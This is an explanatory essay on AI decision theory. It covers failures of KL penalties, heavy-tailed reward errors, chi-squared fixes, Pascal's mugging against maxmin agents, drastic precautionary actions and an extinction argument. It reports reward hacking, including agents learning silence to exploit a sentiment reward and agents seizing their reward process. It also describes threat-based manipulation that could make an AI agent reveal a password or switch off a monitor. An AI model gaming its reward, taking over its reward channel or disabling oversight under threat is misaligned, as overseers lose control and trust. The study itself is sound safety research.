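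Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the person's behaviour and halves a model's prior weight for each extra bit in its description. Let E be a simple event that has never happened before. Each model has a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that the person will maximize the agent's reward. Describing the twin takes D extra bits to specify E, the reward and the search for a good policy, so its prior weight is at least 2^−D times the original's.

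Evidence from before E cannot distinguish the twins from the originals. When E happens, the imitator still assigns reward-maximizing behaviour a probability of at least 2^−D. An agent that switches to that behaviour therefore diverges from the imitator by at most D bits in total, however long it continues. If the limit on the agent's lifetime divergence is D bits or more, the agent can wait for E and then pursue near-maximal reward.

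Cohen and Hutter used a similar device in their safety theorem, but their agent took the minimum over its models, so an improbable model could block a dangerous plan. The Bayesian imitator averages over its models, so an improbable model makes a dangerous policy available.

More training data would not help much. The bound depends on how long the imitator watched the person only through the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

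The theorem is alarming only if near-maximal reward is bad for people. Cohen and colleagues argue that it often would be, because a capable agent could secure its reward by taking control of the process that provides it. The theorem also relies on an ideal imitator that no computer can run, so they used a language model to test whether a neural network, like the imitator, tends not to rule out simple behaviour.

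### The silent teacher

In the experiment, an agent plays a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The language model Mixtral-8x7B, without fine-tuning, writes the student's lines and serves as the agent's base policy. After each reply from the student, the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rates the reply. Each conversation lasts 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

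The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, as developers usually do. The agent either found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty or learned nothing. So they built a network that cannot exceed a set KL divergence over the whole conversation, and trained agents with limits of 10 and 20 nats.

The agents learned to say nothing, because silence from the teacher tends to produce an empty reply from the student, which counts as neutral and earns 0.5. The agents with 20 nats used much of their allowance on the first few empty turns. After that, more silence was likely under the base model, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded turns into the conversation. The agents with 10 nats followed the same strategy with less success.

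| Comparison by GPT-3.5-turbo | Agent with the higher limit judged better | Alternative judged better |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 84.7% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 82.3% |

Lengthening the conversation under the same total KL limit reduced the divergence per token but did not make the behaviour more normal. Empty turns stayed about as frequent under a 10-nat limit and became more frequent under a 20-nat limit. A small divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a model still behaves like its base model.

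Always showing a behaviour that would otherwise occur in one in 22,000 conversations requires a KL divergence of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agents were further from human behaviour than their distance from the base model suggested. That supports the central step of the argument, that an optimizer can redirect an imitator into simple behaviour people would not show while keeping the KL divergence small. But the experiment involved no unprecedented event, silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its being optimal, and the resulting behaviour was rude rather than dangerous.

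### Rewards with extreme errors

A KL penalty can fail even with a perfectly trustworthy base policy if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential function. They proved that when the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

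Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. The base policy then produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces such errors 1% of the time, and otherwise matches the base policy, raises the expected reward by about 15 with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs raises the expected reward by the same amount with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the probability of an error above t were e^−t, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of outputs would raise the expected reward by 10, but the divergence would be almost 10 nats.

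If true utility has no heavy tail, such a policy is hardly more useful than the base policy, because it behaves normally almost all the time. The "catastrophe" in the title refers to this lack of improvement, and the theorem does not show that the policy does harm.

An inequality in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) helps to connect this result with the hidden adversary. If h(x) is the size of the reward's error on output x, then for any positive β

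E_π[h] ≤ β KL(π‖π₀) + β log E_π₀[exp(h/β)].

The last term depends only on the base policy. If the errors are light-tailed and β is large enough, the term is finite, so limiting the divergence also limits the average error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the term is infinite for every β, so these errors always fall outside the adversary's set.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility is light-tailed but has no upper limit, weakening the penalty eventually raises expected true utility without limit. This can fail without independence. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of true utility but is large only when utility is middling. If the agent selects outputs with extremely high reward, it mostly selects for error, and true utility ends up no better than average.

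Their tests found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores of 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. The evidence from random strings was less clear. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the reference policy by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it cannot exclude a more serious flaw.

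Other researchers have nevertheless seen quality fall as models optimize a learned reward. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors in real reward models are not independent of quality. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human ratings has worked so far.

The simplest remedy for heavy tails is to clip the reward to a fixed range. This is harmless if extreme scores are meaningless, but a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one. Clipping also does nothing about the Bayesian imitator, because in Cohen and colleagues' theorem the agent's utility already lies between 0 and 1.

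### An imitator that asks for help

To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose applying worst-case reasoning to the imitator. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person, selected by the same rule as in Bengio and colleagues' 2024 guardrail, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it.

Suppose three plausible models of a person give actions A, B and C probabilities of (0.7, 0.3, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model gives it, which is 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0 for C. These add up to 0.8, and the other 0.2 is the probability that it asks the person for help. An agent with a finite divergence from this imitator can never take action C, because the imitator gives C probability 0, whereas a Bayesian average of the models would have left C possible.

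As long as the true model stays in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so any limit on the agent's divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. The true model is as likely to stay in the set here as it was for the guardrail.

The probability of asking for help falls to zero over time, but people have to remain available to give it. An agent tied so closely to human behaviour may never be much more capable than people. The larger obstacle is computation, since nobody knows how to approximate this imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues mention an ensemble of models as a possible step, but hesitate to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might leave out the model that matters.

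### Chi-squared penalties

The other proposed repair replaces KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π‖π₀) = E_π[π(x)/π₀(x)] − 1.

The quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a chi-squared divergence of 9. The policy that produces a one-in-a-billion output 10% of the time has a chi-squared divergence of about 10 million, even though its KL divergence is lower than the quantilizer's.

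This penalty also limits the effect of many heavy-tailed errors. The new policy can change the average of any quantity with finite variance under the base policy by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the base policy, where χ² is the new policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy. In the example with tail probability 1/t³, the standard deviation is about 0.87, so a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 can raise the average error by at most 0.87. The policy that raised it by 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

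*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO's formula uses the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new and old probabilities. The paper's method, χPO, uses a different function of that ratio, which requires changing one line of code. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can match any policy that the preference data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. Methods with only a KL penalty may need data that cover every policy the model could adopt. The guarantee for χPO assumes that a single underlying reward explains people's choices, and the paper shows that no method can achieve the same guarantee without that assumption.

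Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, treat flawed rewards more generally. They assume that the stated reward has a correlation r with the true one under the base policy. If training improves the stated reward by g standard deviations, the true reward improves by at least

(g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, a gain of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.40. If the same gain required a divergence of 4, the formula would guarantee no improvement at all.

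Their divergence compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there, so it also reflects where the actions lead. They tested it on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and on a language model trained with human feedback. In the traffic task, the stated reward was average speed and the true aim was short journeys. Penalties based on this divergence gave a higher true reward in all four settings than penalties on actions alone. The chi-squared version was less sensitive to its coefficient than the KL version and often did better. The method's weak point is that a designer can measure r only by knowing the true reward on a sample of behaviour.

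A chi-squared penalty would also penalize the silent teacher's strategy far more heavily than a KL penalty would. A switch with a KL divergence of 20 nats can have a chi-squared divergence of nearly 500 million. But the penalty still measures distance from the imitator, so it offers no protection where the imitator assigns high probability to something people would never do.

### Whether developers still use the penalty

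In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained with KL penalties. Methods published in 2026 use them less consistently. The penalty is still standard for training on human ratings, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and an October paper, *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026).

Practice varies more in training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer or runs tests on the model's code. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes a KL penalty as a common addition. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) includes it in the standard objective but, following other recent work, sets its coefficient to zero. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers who drop the penalty consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. That paper favours keeping it, because models trained on verifiable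 rewards often lose diversity. Every mixture of correct answers earns the same pass-or-fail reward, and the penalty steers training toward the mixture closest to the base model.

Wang and colleagues also cite large training runs that succeeded without a penalty. They call the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a faulty reward can move the model but doesn't fix the reward. In their experiments on a small model, none of which used a penalty, the training methods reached their best quality, as measured by a separate reward model, at 27 to 45 nats of KL divergence per response. Cohen and colleagues' agents had already learned to stay silent with 20 nats, so a limit tight enough to prevent such shortcuts might also prevent much of the improvement that developers want.

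There is still evidence that the penalty reduces the exploitation of flawed rewards. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) associates smaller penalties with more exploitation. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), training on a learned reward without a penalty usually brought only modest improvement, and adding a KL penalty worked fairly well. Penalizing large gradients during training mostly worked better than the KL penalty.

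With a KL coefficient of zero, the adversary cannot lower any reward, so the objective does not protect against errors in the reward. Verifiable rewards reduce this risk in one respect, because a pass-or-fail score cannot have heavy-tailed errors. But a model can still find incorrect answers that pass the check, and nothing in the objective discourages it from giving them every time.

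## Thought experiments on huge promises and threats at tiny probabilities

Most theorems about pessimistic and infra-Bayesian agents assume that rewards have upper and lower limits. Without these limits, a good or bad enough outcome can outweigh everything else an agent cares about, even if its probability is one in a trillion. Philosophers have examined this problem mainly through stories in which a stranger promises or threatens such an outcome.

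### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Even 3↑↑↑3, a far smaller number, is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high.

An agent that favours simple hypotheses would consider the threat very improbable, but not improbable enough to offset the number of deaths threatened. Even if it took 1,000 bits to describe a world in which the threat is real, and each bit halved the probability, the probability would be about 10^−301 and the expected number of deaths would still be unimaginably large. Naming a much larger number takes only a few more bits, so the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. A person would probably dismiss the threat, but Yudkowsky worried about an AI that did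 the calculation and had no other standard by which to reject the answer.

Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) replaces the threat with a promise. Its main character, Pascal, values every happy day of life equally, without limit, and carries a wallet worth one happy day to him. An unarmed mugger claims to have magic powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that the claim is true and that the mugger will keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet. The promise is worth 100 happy days in expectation and the wallet is worth one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

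Pascal gives a better answer earlier in the dialogue, when the mugger offers to repay 2,000 times the wallet's contents. He replies that the mugger is much less likely to honour a large promise than a small one. Pascal later gives up this defence by naming a single probability for promises of every size.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines the general principle, fanaticism, as the view that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V large enough that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. An agent that maximizes expected value and puts no limit on value is fanatical, because εV is greater than v whenever V is above v/ε. If v is 1,000 lives and ε is one in a billion, V must be more than a trillion lives.

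Hájek and Jackson point out in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that the problem arises even if the mugger says nothing. Any passer-by has some tiny chance of being a magician who rewards unprompted gifts, so Pascal should apparently keep giving wallets away. But a passer-by might also be a magician who punishes such gifts, and it is hard to say how the calculation comes out once Pascal takes all these possibilities seriously.

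### What a credal set changes

Suppose the price is c, the stranger promises V, and p is the probability that paying leads to V. Refusing is worth 0 and paying is worth pV − c. If the agent has a credal set, p varies across the distributions in it. A maxmin agent refuses whenever the lowest value of pV is below c. Under maximality, an agent may refuse if pV is at most c under at least one distribution.

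A single sceptical distribution in the set is therefore enough to make a maxmin agent refuse, however large the promise becomes. That distribution can give the promise a probability of zero, or it can make the probability p fall faster than the promised value V rises. If p = 1/V², for example, a promise of a trillion has an expected value of one trillionth. Maximality permits refusal but doesn't require it, because paying may have the higher expected value under other distributions in the set.

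A tiny but fixed lower bound on the probability doesn't stop the agent from paying. If the lowest probability in the set is 10^−30 for promises of every size, a promise of 10^31 has an expected value of at least 10, so the agent should pay 5 for it under every distribution. The sceptical distribution also can't be one that penalizes hypotheses only for their length, because Yudkowsky's argument applies to it. If a finite set contained only such distributions, paying would be better under all of them once the promise was large enough.

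### Infinite rewards and the dispute over zero

In Pascal's wager, believing in God brings infinite happiness if God exists, so any positive probability that God exists gives belief an infinite expected value. Rinard (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability*, considers someone whose credence that God exists is vague over all the values between 0 and 1/100, excluding 0. Every credence in this range favours belief, so the wager survives. Neiva, in *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, gets the same result for five decision rules, including maxmin and maximality, when the range has a lower bound above zero.

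A person can therefore resist an infinite prize only if their credal set includes zero. A finite promise is easier to resist because, however large V is, some of the values between 0 and 1/100 are smaller than c/V. Under maximality, the same person may therefore refuse Bostrom's mugger. A maxmin agent would also refuse, if we take an option's lower expectation to be the limit that its expected values approach.

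Hájek (2000), in *Objecting vaguely to Pascal's wager*, argued that the wager fails for someone whose imprecise credence in God's existence includes zero. Pascal's conclusion is supposed to hold for every probability function except a strict atheist's. Hájek observed that these functions could belong to different people or together describe one person's vague opinion. If that opinion includes the atheist's function, its functions do not all favour belief. This assumes that a life without religion is better if God does not exist, since otherwise even the atheist's function gives no reason to avoid belief.

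In *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, Duncan (2003) replied that it is dogmatic to include zero in the range of probabilities for God's existence. Updating on evidence never raises a probability of zero, so the lower bound would stay at zero even if a voice boomed from above and a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, appeared in the sky. Someone with such a range would also refuse to pay a penny for a ticket worth $100 million if God exists.

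Rinard also holds that no rational person's range for a contingent claim, one that could be true or false, includes zero. Neiva accepts this for God's existence but not for all contingent claims, because ordinary updating gives probability zero to whatever the evidence has ruled out. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* suggest that Pascal's remark that reason can decide nothing about whether God exists might support a credence that is vague over the whole range from 0 to 1. Rinard's *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* argues that such a wide range conflicts with plausible judgments about which claims deserve more confidence, and sometimes prevents learning.

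Duncan's objection is serious for anybody who wants an agent to learn, but it has less force in the mugging case, where the agent doesn't need to assign a probability of zero. With p = 1/V², a promise of 10^12 starts with a probability of 10^−24. Evidence that favoured the stranger's story by a factor of 10^20 would raise this to about 10^−4, and an agent using this sceptical distribution would then favour paying. The agent can still learn from evidence about any particular promise, although it needs more evidence for larger ones.

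Duncan's other reply is that two common alternatives to the maxmin decision rule recommend belief even if the range of probabilities includes zero. An agent using either rule also pays the mugger. Take a promise of 10^12, a price of 5 and a probability between 0 and 10^−9, so that paying is worth between −5 and 995. An agent that minimizes its largest possible regret pays, because refusing could leave it 995 worse off and paying could leave it only 5 worse off. An agent that gives the best case a weight of 1% and the worst case 99% values paying at 0.01 × 995 − 0.99 × 5 = 5, so it also pays. If the weight on the best case and the upper probability are fixed and above zero, a large enough promise will get the agent to pay. A designer who softened maxmin in this way to make an agent less timid would therefore make it vulnerable to huge promises again.

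### Threats reverse the result

Now suppose the stranger threatens a harm of 10^12 unless the agent pays 5. The probability that the threat is real again ranges from 0 to 10^−9, and paying would prevent the harm.

| Stranger's claim | Expected value of refusing | Expected value of paying | Maxmin | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of 10^12 | 0 | −5 to 995 | Refuses | Permits either |
| Threat of 10^12 | −1,000 to 0 | −5 | Pays | Permits either |

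A maxmin agent resists a threat only if, under every distribution in its credal set, the expected harm is smaller than the loss from complying. Including a distribution that gives the threatened harm zero probability therefore doesn't protect the agent, as the equivalent would against a promise. Widening the credal set can make the agent less vulnerable to promises and more vulnerable to threats, but never the reverse.

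Under the status quo rule, the agent keeps its money in both cases, because paying is not better under the distribution that gives the stranger's story zero probability. But if the agent were already paying the stranger every week, it would continue under the same rule, because stopping is not better under all the distributions either.

Duncan found the same reversal in Pascal's wager. If God's punishment for unbelief is finite, maxmin permits unbelief only when the agent's highest probability that God exists is at most the harm of false belief divided by the harm of the punishment. For a punishment 1,000 times as bad as false belief, the limit is one in 1,000. In the mugging, the limit is 5/10^12, and the agent's highest probability is 200 times that. If the punishment is infinite, maxmin permits unbelief only for an agent who gives God's existence a probability of exactly zero.

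Threats are close to the cases in which people usually defend maxmin, so it is hard to dismiss the rule as too pessimistic. Duncan cites the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule reasonable when probabilities are unknown or very insecure, the chosen option's worst case is still satisfactory, and the worst cases of the rejected options are intolerable. Losing five units is not intolerable, so these conditions don't support using maxmin to refuse a promise, but they do seem to support using it to give in to a threat.

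Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post doubted that paying would help, since a stranger with such powers might kill people anyway, or might kill them only if the agent paid. If the agent gives the harm the same upper probability either way, its worst-case expected value is −1,000 if it refuses and −1,005 if it pays, so it refuses. Another commenter replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Even a slight tendency to do so is enough to make the agent pay, because it pays if doing so lowers the upper probability of harm by more than 0.5%, from 10^−9 to below 0.995 × 10^−9.

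### Agents that strangers can address

An AI agent that reads email or web pages can receive claims from anyone. If it followed maxmin with a wide credal set, it would ignore extravagant promises and give in to extravagant threats, so people who wanted something from it would learn to threaten it. They could also demand more money by threatening a larger harm. With a fixed upper probability of 10^−9, the agent would pay up to 1,000 to avert a harm of 10^12, and up to a million to avert a harm of 10^15. It would also reveal a password or switch off a monitor if it valued what it lost at less than the expected harm.

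*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 blog post, proposes a separate remedy for threats. An agent can commit in advance to ignoring blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. The post notes that this does nothing about Bostrom's promise, which is supposed to benefit both sides. Maxmin does block that promise, so the two remedies complement each other. But a maxmin agent might not make the commitment by itself, because in the worst case the person it ignores is telling the truth. The designer would probably have to build the commitment in.

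Even together, the two don't cover every case. Suppose the stranger threatens nobody but warns that a disaster worth −10^12 is coming, which a payment of 5 would prevent. The commitment doesn't apply because this isn't blackmail. As with the threat, refusing has an expected value between −1,000 and 0 and paying has an expected value of −5, so the maxmin agent pays. The agent's choice depends on which option has the terrible worst case, and a stranger can often control that by choosing what story to tell.

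An agent that can ask a mentor is better protected. Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers simple events that have never happened before, and giving in to a stranger's threat could be one of them. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would then probably hand the decision to its mentor. Limits on its rewards would not protect it on their own, because if even one world-model in its top set predicts zero reward after a refusal, the worst-case value of refusing is zero. The protection therefore depends on how well the mentor judges threats.

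### Rival defences

Other defences against the mugging change the agent's values or its probabilities and need no credal set.

| Defence | Huge promise | Huge threat | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower limits on utility | Refuses if the probability is low enough | Refuses if the probability is low enough | Passes up very large gains to avoid small risks |
| Ignoring probabilities below a threshold | Refuses | Refuses | Can lose money for certain over a series of bets |
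| Prior that penalizes large claims | Refuses | Refuses | Needs enormous evidence to accept a large claim that is true |
| Credal set that reaches zero, with maxmin | Refuses | Pays if the upper expected harm exceeds the price | Lets strangers extract payments by threats |

Suppose utility is bounded, so that no outcome can be worth more than a million units or less than minus a million. An agent that would otherwise get zero will then never give up 5 units for a chance of a reward if that chance is below five in a million. The same holds for giving up 5 units to avert a harm.

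Ignoring small probabilities seems even simpler, but it requires choosing a threshold. Hájek and Jackson describe a warlord who has a medicine that could save millions of lives. The warlord will release it if you hand over your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Paying seems much more reasonable here than in the mugging, although snow in Los Angeles is extremely unlikely. Hájek and Jackson doubt that lowering the threshold is enough to sort such cases correctly.

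The third defence formalises what Bostrom's Pascal said at first. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* describes a "leverage penalty" that grew out of a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson. The agent gives a low prior probability to any hypothesis in which one person can affect a vast number of others. If the penalty grows at least as fast as the number of people affected, larger claims no longer have larger expected values. Yudkowsky objected that if a claim involved enough people, an agent with this prior would still reject it after seeing very strong evidence for it.

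*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, also argues that every defence has a drawback. It shows that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

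Unless an agent is timid, it will accept a cut of 1% of the current probability of a benefit in exchange for a large enough increase in the benefit's size. If it starts with a guaranteed benefit and makes 2,000 such trades, the probability falls to about two in a billion. An agent with transitive preferences must prefer this tiny chance of an enormous benefit to the guaranteed one.

Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. An agent that rejects it must decline attractive trade-offs. It must also either rank gambles inconsistently across pairs with the same structure or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. And its rankings must depend on remote events that its choices cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. If its utility is bounded, for example, the value it places on saving more lives can depend on how much happiness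 the world has already contained. Often the agent must also reject a ranking of gambles that it knows it would accept if it learned more. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) shows that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles: a weak dominance principle, the principle that preferences never form a cycle, and the principle that for any outcome there is a better one and a worse one.

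Imprecise credences do not avoid this dilemma. When the probabilities are known, maxmin and maximality both reduce to maximizing expected value. An agent that puts no limit on value will then pay 5 for a ticket in an audited lottery with one chance in 10^15 of winning 10^18, because the ticket's expected value is 1,000. The agent is still fanatical when it knows the probabilities, and resists only promises whose probabilities the evidence does not support.

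That distinction could separate the warlord from the mugger. Weather records might support a lower bound above zero on the probability of snow in Los Angeles, but no comparable evidence supports one for magic powers. The distinction helps less against the mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), who appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic credences about how everyday actions might affect it. An agent has less reason to include zero in its range of credences for such claims.

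Imprecision also makes the third defence easier to accept. A precise agent has to adopt the penalty on large claims as its own prior, which makes it stubborn in the way Yudkowsky objected to. An imprecise agent that uses maxmin will refuse the promise as long as the penalizing prior is one of the distributions it considers plausible. This advantage disappears against a threat, because a maxmin agent will pay if even one of its distributions lacks the penalty.

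## Cases in which worst-case reasoning recommends drastic action

A maxmin agent gives in to a stranger's threat because refusing has the worse worst case. The same reasoning can lead it to take drastic action even when no one is threatening it, if doing nothing might go badly. Maxmin is sure to favour inaction only if inaction is safe under every plausible model, and in many real problems no option is that safe.

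Suppose an agent controls part of an electricity grid and receives an alarm about a fault that could spread. Based on its evidence, the probability p that the alarm is real is between 0.001 and 0.2. Waiting causes a loss of 1,000 if the alarm is real and no loss if it is false. Cutting off a region causes a loss of 100 either way. Asking an operator causes a loss of 5 if the alarm is false and, because of the delay, 300 if it is real.

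| Option | Expected value | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −1,000p | −1 | −10 | −200 |
| Cut off the region | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Ask the operator | −(5 + 295p) | −5.3 | −8 | −64 |

If the agent can only wait or cut, the lower expectation is −200 for waiting and −100 for cutting, so a maxmin agent cuts. An agent with a precise credence of 0.01 waits, and would cut only if its credence were above 0.1. The low end of the range doesn't affect the maxmin agent's choice, and it would cut even if the range started at zero.

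Whether this is a mistake depends on how often such alarms are real. If 1% are real, cutting every time loses 100,000 over 1,000 alarms, while waiting loses 10,000. If 20% are real, waiting loses 200,000 and cutting is the better policy. The agent cannot tell which rate is correct, and maxmin always cuts to guard against the 20% rate.

If the agent can also ask, the lower expectation of asking is −64, the best of the three, so the maxmin agent asks, as does the agent with a credence of 0.01. The drastic result therefore came partly from the short list of options. But a designer cannot count on there being a third option that does little harm, and waiting for one can do damage. In *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of reinforcement learning methods, delays reduced a simulated hopping robot's score by about two-thirds, because the robot falls when corrections come late.

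### When acting and not acting are both new

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has some protection against this. They prove that, with high probability, the agent never causes a simple unprecedented event unless its mentor has done so first, and that causing one is never useful by the agent's own worst-case estimate. If nobody has ever cut off a region, for example, the agent has no reason to do it as a precaution.

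But leaving this kind of alarm unanswered may be unprecedented too. The theorem treats waiting like any other action, so one world-model predicts zero reward forever after the first cut, and another predicts the same after the first unanswered alarm. If both models are in the agent's top set, cutting and waiting each have a worst-case value of zero, so the agent's pessimism makes it leave the choice to its mentor without favoring either action.

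This makes the assumption of a safe mentor much stronger. In familiar situations a mentor can be safe by doing what it usually does, but here it has to know which of two new actions is right. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the mentor acts in the same time step, so asking causes no delay. If a grid operator takes ten minutes to answer, the effect is the same as choosing to wait.

If the agent is less pessimistic, its choice may depend on which event is easier to describe, regardless of which is more dangerous. Suppose the true model has a current weight of 0.005, and that specifying the first cut takes 20 bits and specifying the first unanswered alarm takes 30. The two punishing models then have weights of about 5 × 10^−9 and 5 × 10^−12. If 1 − β is 10^−9, the top set must contain the model that punishes cutting but may omit the one that punishes waiting, and the agent then refuses to cut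 but is willing to wait. If the description lengths were swapped, it might cut.

The mentor's early decisions also matter. Each time the mentor waits through an alarm and the rewards continue, the evidence rules out a model that predicted zero reward for waiting, but it doesn't weaken the model that punishes cutting. After enough false alarms the agent will wait without deferring to the mentor, and it may then wait through a real alarm. A larger top set could include models that punish waiting in more specific circumstances. However, in a comment on Cohen and Hutter's proposal, the AI researcher Rohin Shah noted that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might always defer, and so be useless.

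### Risks on every side

Lawyers have had a similar argument about the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires regulators to restrict an activity until someone shows that it is safe. Under the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982, activities should not proceed when their possible adverse effects "are not fully understood". Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objected that the principle, taken literally, forbids every option, including inaction and strict regulation, because each creates some risk to health or the environment.

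Sunstein's explanation of why the precautionary principle seems to offer guidance is useful to agent designers. People dislike losses from the status quo more than they regret missing equal gains, and they tend to believe that nature is benign. Both habits lead them to treat the status quo as the baseline without noticing, so they overlook the risks of leaving things alone. They also focus on how bad an outcome is and neglect its probability.

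Maxmin avoids the paralysis because it ranks risky options by their worst cases instead of forbidding them all, and in the grid example it gives a definite answer. However, that answer may be drastic, and it depends on which harms the modeller remembered to include. If the modeller left out the region's hospitals, cutting would look far safer than it is. *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein, 2005) lists war among the principle's possible applications, and recommends balancing costs against benefits instead. That is good advice when the probabilities are roughly known, but an agent with a wide credal set still has to decide which probabilities to use.

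### An argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew (2022) gives a much more extreme case in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*. Longtermists hold that people should devote a large share of their resources to making a long, happy future more likely. Pettigrew observes that most efforts to do this also make a long, miserable future more likely, though by a smaller amount. An agent that maximizes expected value can accept that added risk, but a risk-averse agent may do better by its own standards to hasten human extinction.

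Pettigrew's case concerns risk aversion, not ambiguity aversion, because the argument works even when all the probabilities are known. Suppose a happy future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a miserable future −100, and that 60% of long futures are happy. One risk-averse rule starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds the gain from each step up to the next better outcome, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. A plan is then worth −100, plus 100 times the squared probability of avoiding misery, plus 100 times the squared probability of a happy future.

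| Plan | Happy | Extinct | Miserable | Expected value | Risk-averse value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay extinction | 36% | 40% | 24% | 12 | −29.3 |
| Do nothing | 30% | 50% | 20% | 10 | −27.0 |
| Hasten extinction | 24% | 60% | 16% | 8 | −23.7 |

The two rules rank the plans in opposite orders. Under this risk-averse rule, a guaranteed long future is better than extinction only if its chance of being happy is above 71%, whereas under expected value the chance need only be above 50%. Whether the risk-averse rule favors extinction therefore depends on how good the future is likely to be and how strong the risk aversion is.

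A maxmin agent that knew these probabilities would maximize expected value and delay extinction. But if it knew only that the chance of a long future being happy is between 40% and 90%, it would reach Pettigrew's conclusion for a different reason. The expected value of a long future would then range from −20 to 80, and the agent would judge that future by the lower figure and prefer extinction.

People can work on making the future better as well as longer, but a risk-averse agent would prefer this to certain extinction only if it greatly improved the odds of a happy future. Raising the share of happy futures from 60% to 70%, with extinction still at 50%, gives a risk-averse value of −15.5. That is better than raising the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but worse than certain extinction, which has a value of 0.

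Another reply questions whether moral choices should be so risk-averse. Pettigrew argues in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* that morality requires a risk-averse rule. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Lara Buchak similarly holds that a high degree of risk avoidance should be the default when a choice mainly affects future people. Critics answer that such choices also determine who will exist, so it is unclear whose attitudes to risk the default is meant to respect.

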